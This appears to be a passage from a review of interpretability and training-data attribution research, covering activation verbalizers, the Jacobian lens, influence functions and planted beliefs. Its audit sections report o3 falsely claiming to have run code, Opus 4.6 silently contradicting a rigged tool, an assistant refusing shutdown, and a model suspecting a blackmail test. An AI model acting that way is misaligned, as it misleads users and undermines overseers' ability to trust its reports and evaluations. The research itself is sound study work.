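A researcher could also detect the hint's influence without looking inside the model, by changing the user's suggestion to 3 and checking whether the "cosine" became 0.6. The attribution graph goes further by showing the path from the suggested answer back to the intermediate figure, so it can distinguish a model that works backwards from one that becomes careless when someone proposes an answer.

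### Putting activations into words

Attribution graphs take practice to read, and they can include only the features that the copy has learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system trained to describe activations in ordinary English. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing that activation. The *reconstructor* is trained to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

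If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because its output is words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to better reconstructions.

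To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which means that much of the activation survives translation into English and back. These scores don't measure how many of the English sentences are true.

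This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. In early runs, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. This made the style readable, but it also built in Opus's guesses about what activations contain, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the words.

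They then returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit and the rhyme "habit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction, which they added to the model's activation at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

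The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. It may only have made words like "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers and asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't add the word "odd", so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the result was fragile, and the setup did not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

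The descriptions often contain made-up claims. One description of the couplet quoted an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. False claims did not become rarer with training. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

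All these checks concern claims about the text, which researchers can look up, but there is no such record of what the model was computing. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. Suppose an activation from the footbridge file encodes only that this is an engineering report and a verdict comes next. The verbalizer might write that the model has compared the loads with the girders, because that comparison usually comes before the verdict in such reports. The engineer would then have a second plausible explanation that might be unfaithful.

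### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) presents the *Jacobian lens*, a method for reading activations without using a second model to describe them. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one activation in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations. For small changes, the effect is roughly proportional to the change, so a table of slopes, called a *Jacobian*, can describe it. If raising one activation in the middle layer by 0.01 raises an activation in the final layer by 0.03, the slope for that pair is 3.

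The slopes vary with the context. In another prompt, the same change might raise the final number by only 0.01, a slope of 1. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the slopes over 1,000 prompts and over many positions in each:

J = average of (change in final activation / change in middle activation).

The average slope is 2 for the two prompts in the example. Averaging separates a concept the model could mention in many situations from one that happens to affect the output in a particular prompt.

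To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W converts them to token scores, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The tokens with the highest scores form the readout.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this concept, the researchers measured how far the activation pointed in the "spider" direction and how far in the "ant" direction. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

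The experiment was repeated on 50 questions that depend on an unspoken intermediate fact. The swap changed the model's first choice to the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. If the "ant" direction had worked only because it already contained some trace of "6", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

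The readouts can also show the order of several steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5's readouts gave 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. In other experiments, changing activations at different depths showed that the same layers mattered for the answer.

Much of a concept's representation lies outside what the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for the intermediate facts without using the lens, then split each direction into a readable part, which a few lens directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The readable part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also kept the change from re-entering the readable part in later layers.

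The same part of the activations affected what models could report. After Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport, the researchers replaced only the readable part of that concept with the readable part of another sport. The new sport often became one of the model's most likely answers. Across categories, this happened in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The researchers compare this result with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

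This might help explain the addition case. Swapping number words often failed in their experiments. One possibility they raise is that models handle small numbers outside the representations the lens can read. If the two pathways for 36 + 59 work there, the model may be unable to put them into words and may describe the school method instead. Another possibility is that the lens has the wrong directions for numbers.

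### What the lens misses

The representations that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. That percentage doesn't measure their share of the computation, and a small component can decide an answer. But many tasks seem not to need these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" in its activations.

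| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readouts during all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. A word in the readout is therefore a sign that the concept is present, but the model may not be using it. Herrmann and Levinstein draw this distinction between representing something and relying on it.

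In other tasks the information did not even appear in the readouts. When the model continued a passage with lines of equal length, it broke each line in about the right place, but the readouts showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and altering them changed the length the model reported.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification barely changed. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact dropped to nearly zero. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell much less if the model could write a chain of thought, presumably because it wrote down the intermediate results. This fits the earlier evidence that models rely on written steps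 most when they cannot do the reasoning internally.

These results limit what the engineer could learn from the lens. The title page could influence the verdict without appearing in the readout, because recognising that a file looks like an approved design is a kind of classification, the sort of task the model could still do after the suppression. A readout full of words about loads and girders would be encouraging, and swapping "strong" for "weak" might change the verdict, but neither result would rule out this influence. The lens also has directions only for concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

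### Several explanations for one network

A researcher who can observe every number in a network may still find several explanations that fit it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this with simpler operations. For inputs A and B, two of them are

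(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

Both give the right output for all four pairs of inputs, but they compute different intermediate values. For example, if A and B are both 1, "A or B" is 1, while "A and not B" and "B and not A" are both 0.

Méloux and colleagues tested two common research strategies. In one, a researcher looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then interprets the circuit's neurons. The XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that worked perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

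The other strategy is to start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate values. To test a match, the researcher changes a value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checks that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

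The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Language models are far larger than these networks and perform many more tasks, so it is hard to know which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales has to show why.

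The network's arithmetic is unambiguous, but several higher-level descriptions can fit it, and some of them may be true together. Claude 3.5 Haiku used both a two-step route and a shortcut to reach "Austin", and a network might likewise compute XOR in two ways at once.

Simplicity can't determine which explanation is correct, because several may be equally simple, and a circuit with one extra neuron is not obviously wrong. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that different explanations can coexist if each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. This reply works well for someone who wants to steer a model, but less well for the engineer, who wants to know whether the title page or the loads led to "safe", because those explanations give her different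 reasons to trust the verdict.

### Beliefs and behaviour

Even if researchers agreed on how a network works, they could still disagree about whether it has beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that claims about beliefs, desires and intentions must start from what a model does in many situations. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. An engineer may accept, for a calculation, that a dense crowd will fill a whole bridge, without believing that this will ever happen.

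Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, from acceptance, which also depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences would probably detect both. To tell them apart, researchers could keep the evidence about a bridge's girders fixed and change the consequences of an error, for example by making the bridge a film prop in one conversation and a commuter route in another. If the model treated the girders as strong enough only when the bridge was a film prop, it would have accepted the claim rather than believed it.

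Friedman and Duede also warn that probes can reflect the researcher's categories. In work on Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether the labels were "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". The same internal finding can also support opposite psychological readings. Williams argued that unused rhymes affect how Claude completes a couplet, and that this suggests Claude lacks the firm commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a fallback in mind while carrying out a plan.

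They borrow their general argument from neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They also described how scientists watched weakly electric fish hunt and learned that prey produce signals that affect only a small area of the fish's skin. When the scientists tested such signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the fish's brain that they would otherwise have missed. In both examples, knowing about behaviour helps researchers decide what to look for inside the animal.

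Because belief here means a stable disposition, Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour has to come first. Reading one activation cannot show that the model would give the same verdict tomorrow or under different wording. On questions about process, however, behaviour can suggest which processes to look for but cannot always distinguish between them, as Block's lookup machine and the two programs that print 5050 illustrate. Friedman and Duede object to treating work on models' internals as sufficient, not to the work itself, and their criticism applies most directly to probes that read a representation without testing how the model uses it.

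### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can respond to both criticisms by intervening on the model. Swapping "spider" for "ant" rules out the possibility that "spider" was present but irrelevant, which a probe alone can't do. But passing an intervention test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique, since Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches had all passed one. Makelov and colleagues also warned that an intervention may activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The changed output would then show that the model can use this pathway, but not how it reached its original answer.

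Agreement between methods helps with this worry. Researchers found a planned rhyme in Haiku 3.5 with attribution graphs, in Opus 4.6 with the natural language autoencoder, and in Sonnet 4.5 with the Jacobian lens. In the last case, the first line ended in "night" and the planned word was "fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned word with "light", the rhyming line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check what their autoencoder suggested about a misreported tool result. They also found training data that supported the autoencoder's account of a model's sudden switch to Russian.

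The methods are prone to different errors, so all three are unlikely to falsely indicate the same plan. They are not fully independent, though, because researchers at the same company developed them and the autoencoder study deliberately repeated a test on a poem whose result was already known. Their results agree mainly on which concepts are present and matter, and much less on the exact algorithm that combines them.

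Predicting new cases is a more demanding test. If many processes in the model use one representation of France, replacing it with the representation of China should correctly change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent, without adjusting the swap for each question. Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, using 16 kinds of question. In 192 trials, the predicted answer became the model's first choice 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The failures were concentrated where the original concept had been weak in the readout, so the theory also gave some indication of where its predictions would fail.

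Friedman and Duede ask for *severe tests*, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Suppose an attribution graph suggests that the footbridge model relies on title pages. Researchers could prepare new files that pair weak bridges with professional title pages and sound bridges with amateurish ones. If the graph is right, the model should approve the weak bridges and reject the sound ones, and suppressing the title-page features should reverse both verdicts. A model that relied on the loads would almost certainly not produce these results. The results would not identify every step of the computation, and another algorithm might also fit them. But the engineer would know that, for files like hers, a verdict of "safe" is better evidence of a professional title page than of sound girders.

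## Tracing a belief back to training data

Tests on mismatched files might show that the footbridge model approves weak bridges with professional title pages, but not how it acquired this habit. Perhaps nearly all the engineering reports in its pretraining text ended in approval, or raters later preferred confident verdicts. The most direct test is to remove the suspected documents, train the model again and see whether it still answers "safe". For a large model, each such test would take about as much computing as the original training, so researchers usually estimate the result instead.

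### Estimating the effect of one document

The *influence* of a training document is the estimated change in an output if that document had been given more or less weight in training. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give this formula for the influence of a document z on an output score f:

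influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

In the footbridge case, f could be the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "safe". Its gradient, ∇f, is a list with one number per weight, showing how quickly f changes as that weight increases. L(z) is the document's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's text, and ∇L(z) shows how that loss changes with each weight. The formula has a minus sign because training on a document lowers its loss. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the fact that changing some weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data more than changing others.

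A document therefore has a large positive influence if the changes that make it easier to predict also make "safe" more probable.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and its training documents are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to their average, 5. If the output is θ itself, ∇f and the curvature H are both 1. The gradient of the loss for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence of 9 is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4. Each of the three documents contributes a third of the average loss, so multiplying this influence by 1/3 gives the estimated effect of adding a second 9, an increase of 1.33. Retraining on 2, 4, 9 and 9 gives an average of 6, an increase of only 1. The estimate is too high because the formula extends a straight line from the current weight. With a million documents, adding one would change θ so little that the error would be negligible.

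### Applying the formula to large models

Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion weights. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for the largest model, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. They also limited the calculation to the small neural networks in each layer, leaving out attention.

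Even with a faster calculation, the formula assumes that training has found a single best set of weights. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their results more narrowly, as estimates of how the finished model would change if it fitted one document slightly better while staying close to its current weights and predictions. They expect these estimates to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new circuit.

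In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its subject; one was about the Anglican church in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave the ship's computer, Hal, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Larger models generally drew on passages with related themes, and the influence was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few that the model might have copied.

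A fine-tuned assistant had written the reply, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influence on the pretrained model. Their results suggest where the model could have learned to write such a reply, but not why later training left the assistant inclined to give it. They also found that a passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Training on a report whose verdict comes before its calculations may therefore have taught the footbridge model little about getting from calculations to verdicts.

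### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to ask whether models retrieve their reasoning from training text or learn a procedure they can apply to new problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

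Ranking the whole pretraining corpus for even one question would take about as much computing as pretraining, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) and searched the most influential ones for the answers.

| What the top documents contained | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
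| The answer to a reasoning question (top 500) | 7.4% of questions | None |
| A method for calculating a slope (top 100) | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

The methods for slopes appeared as code or general mathematics. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such pattern, nor did most control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

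Missing answers do not fully explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these ranked below the top 500. They conclude that the models combined procedures from many documents instead of looking up the results.

The models might instead have relied for reasoning on very rare documents, which a sample of this size could have missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant and because a model should hardly need rare documents to subtract small numbers. Their argument is persuasive for simple arithmetic but less so for specialised engineering. If their conclusion also holds for engineering, the footbridge model could have learned to compare loads with girders from thousands of unrelated calculations,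 but the opening date it gives for a famous bridge would depend more on documents that state the date.

Experiments that change the training data indirectly support the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract data generated by algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of such data improve different reasoning skills. But in these papers "procedural" means that a program generated the data, whereas Ruis and colleagues use the word for documents that show how to solve a problem.

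### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that earlier studies of pretraining, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, did not properly verify that high-scoring documents had the properties that mattered for the output. Ruis and colleagues read many of the top documents and ran a retraining test on fine-tuning data, in which removing influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But they did not retrain their models from scratch without the high-scoring documents.

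Sindlinger and colleagues did this with much smaller models, similar to GPT-2. To study facts, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", and trained a second model on what was left. They then selected the facts that only the first model had learned and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact came from the removed set when the model was trained on a general collection of text, and at most 26% when it was trained on Wikipedia. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars".

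On Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one part of the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the researchers rescaled the scores in a way that favours short texts. But ranking a partial match highly isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sentence that mentions only Warsaw could still help a model learn to answer "Warsaw".

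A fact may have no source that anyone could remove. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the facts that its training text mentioned often enough to be learnable, and the retrained model lost only 261 of them. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the retrained model may have guessed other answers from related facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining text. The models learned these facts through many small updates and gradually forgot them unless the text repeated them. In other experiments, models could recall facts only if they had seen them worded in different ways.

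These results weaken Ruis and colleagues' findings about facts more than their findings about reasoning, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not test. They also trained each model only once, and influence estimates can vary between training runs. Even so, a list of ten influential documents is a poor substitute for retraining, at least for facts in small models.

Other ways of tracing an answer would produce different lists. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some used gradients, as influence functions do, while others ranked documents by their similarity to the answer in wording, meaning or the activations they produced. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data, but methods that used different kinds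 agreed little. The engineer would need to know which method produced her list to interpret it.

When researchers look for documents that state a fact, the most similar documents can also differ from the most influential ones. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced an influence method called TrackStar and compared it with an ordinary word search. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the word search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Word search can therefore help someone check a claim, but it doesn't show which documents taught the model to make it.

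### Matching the words

A user can get a faster answer by searching the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so it can find the longest match for each part of a response without reading the whole corpus. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. In solving a math competition problem, OLMo calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found that step word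 for word in the training data.

The match can't show whether OLMo memorized that line or learned the formula elsewhere and computed the same result. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true. If the footbridge model wrote "the foundations rest on rock", the tool might find the phrase in hundreds of reports on other bridges. When a phrase appears in more than ten places, the tool picks ten places at random.

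A document can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. For longer pieces of code, OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. The slope documents in Ruis and colleagues' study would be just as hard to find this way, because the method appeared in them with different numbers.

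### Planting a belief

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a belief into a model themselves, so that they know its source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not*, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages, because without such precautions the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

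Their tests check for something close to belief as defined here. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it relied on a claim in other tasks. They tested whether the belief was stable by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the planted beliefs survived. In a test on a reasoning model, thinking for longer before answering made almost no difference.

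Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By the definition used here, this is at most a partial belief.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to examine activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the planted claims as true. In a smaller model, a probe trained to separate planted falsehoods from true statements identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods it identified.

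Claims supplied only in a prompt had weaker effects, as the model used them in its work but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents paired with prompts that stated the facts. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but under repeated objections the models still abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs planted by training on a single fact. How firmly a model defends a claim may therefore be a clue to whether the claim came from training or from the current conversation.

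Researchers can also use a planted belief to test tracing methods, although Slocum and colleagues did not do this. Researchers could ask the model for the baking temperature and check whether a method ranks the synthetic documents above millions of others. *TRAK* (2023) describes an earlier benchmark based on the same idea. In it, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts, pick out the facts it gets right only after this training, and check whether a method can find the abstracts that state them.

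Passing such a test would be good evidence that a method can find documents that agree with one another and appear together late in training, but most beliefs don't form from documents like that. The footbridge model's tendency to approve designs could have built up from years of reports scattered through pretraining, none of which said that bridges with good title pages are safe.

### From Russian replies to faulty data

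Reading a model's internals can sometimes narrow the search for the relevant training data. Early, unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each involving a different language, using their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

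The descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The user's mention of vodka did not seem to explain the switch to Russian, because "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to be responding to small signs that the user's first language was not English.

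This suggested that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language. The model would then have learned to guess the original language from whatever traces remained in the prompt. The researchers later found training examples that fitted this description.

They could search for these examples because the hypothesis specified both parts of the faulty pairs. An influence function would have to score the data one document at a time, and a search for matching text would have found many ordinary passages in Russian. The discovery makes the explanation convincing, since predicting such an odd error and then finding it would be quite a coincidence if the explanation were wrong. A stricter test would be to retrain the model with the pairs corrected and see whether the switching stopped.

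### Knowing the source but not the inference

Suppose a perfect tracing method showed that the footbridge model's "safe" depended on 10,000 engineering reports. Each report might have a professional title page, a comparison of loads with girders, and a verdict of approval. A model could learn from these reports both to compare loads and to trust title pages. The method would list much the same reports whether the model compared the loads in the engineer's file or trusted its title page, so the engineer would still need to alter the file or intervene on the activations to find out which it did. Current methods could also miss training that taught the model to look at the title page. The model may have learned this through its attention weights, which both Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues left out of their calculations.

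Tracing also can't establish that the sources were right. The influence formula includes how well the model predicts a document, but not whether the document is true. Forty thousand invented articles could have a large influence on the answer "450°F", just as accurate cookbooks could on "350°F". If the engineer traced her verdict to 10,000 approved designs, she would still have to find out whether those bridges had stood up and how many rejected designs went unpublished.

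## Cases from real use and pre-release audits

When a model does something odd in ordinary use or during an audit, investigators have to work backwards from the behaviour. In an experiment, researchers already know part of the truth because they planted a hint, a preference or a false belief. Cases from use and audits show what models do when nobody has designed the situation to produce a particular result. Some of these cases last several days and have real victims. But investigators often have no comparison run without the suspected cause, and no record of the true cause to check their explanation against.

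Suppose the footbridge model's answer also includes the claim that it checked the girders with a structural analysis program. The engineer can see from the logs whether any such program ran. If none did, she knows the claim is false, but not why the model produced it.

### The laptop that o3 claimed to use

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied a claim of this kind in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). Transluce gave the model no tool for running code, but the model often said that it had run code. In one conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the result into its answer. In another it gave a large number and claimed that a program had confirmed it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several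 times, so the study is a poor guide to how often current models make such claims.

Transluce knew which tools the model had, so it could tell from the outputs that these claims were false. It could only hypothesize about the cause, because the outputs didn't show it and OpenAI did not give outsiders o3's full chain of thought. Some of the hypotheses would apply to any chatbot: models make things up, they tend to go along with what a user assumes, and a model trained with tools may behave as if it still had them when it doesn't.

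Two other hypotheses concern models trained to reason at length. The first is that training may reward only correct final answers, not admitting that the model cannot do what the user asked. The second is that OpenAI's software discarded the model's chain of thought after each reply. When the user asked how it had found the number, the model could no longer read its reasoning, so it had to admit this or invent a method. The second hypothesis could explain the excuses, but not a false claim in the model's first reply, when the reasoning was still available.

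Transluce found similar claims in o1 and o3-mini, two earlier reasoning models, and fewer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not write a long chain of thought before answering. This fits both hypotheses, but the two families also differ in other ways. A better test of the second hypothesis would be to leave the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation and see whether it still made excuses. Testing the first would require retraining, which only OpenAI could do.

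Naming a particular laptop also had no obvious benefit for the model. A person who had done the calculation might well have mentioned one, so the detail fits the role-play account, in which a chatbot replies as a suitable character would. It fits less well with a plan to deceive, though a model could still have learned to add such details because confident replies earned higher ratings.

### A correct answer that contradicted the tool

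During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors found a different problem. The model sometimes ignored a tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that ran code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

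A user would have received the correct answer but misunderstood where it came from. The reply alone could reflect a copying error, a silent correction or an attempt to deceive. To distinguish them, the auditors used their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and returned to it when it answered. Only the descriptions from the point where the model wrote its answer mentioned deception and an incorrect result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive the user.

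An attribution graph supported part of this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on its own. This is good evidence against a copying error, because the model already had the number it later reported.

The evidence about deception is weaker. The autoencoder's explanations often contain false claims and can miss things that are present. The graph confirms that the model had calculated 491, but it does not rule out an intention to mislead the user. It also does not explain why the model preferred its own result. The model may have judged the tool to be wrong, or it may simply give more weight to answers it has already worked out.

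Further tests on outputs could help answer this last question. Auditors could rig the tool to return wrong answers to problems that the model cannot solve on its own. If the model reported the tool's answers to those problems and its own answers to easier ones, that would suggest that it overrides a tool only when it has its own result. Auditors could also tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then mentioned the conflict, its earlier silence would look more like concealment. This case is already closer to an experiment than the o3 study, because the auditors rigged the tool and knew both what it had returned and the right answer.

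### Signs that a model suspects a test

Auditors also need to know whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is accurate, the result is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real company.

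Nobody can directly observe what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions mentioned evaluations more often when the model had more reason to suspect one. They took descriptions from 50 points in each transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if any of them referred to an evaluation. Such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common when the auditors made a test more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 sampled coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

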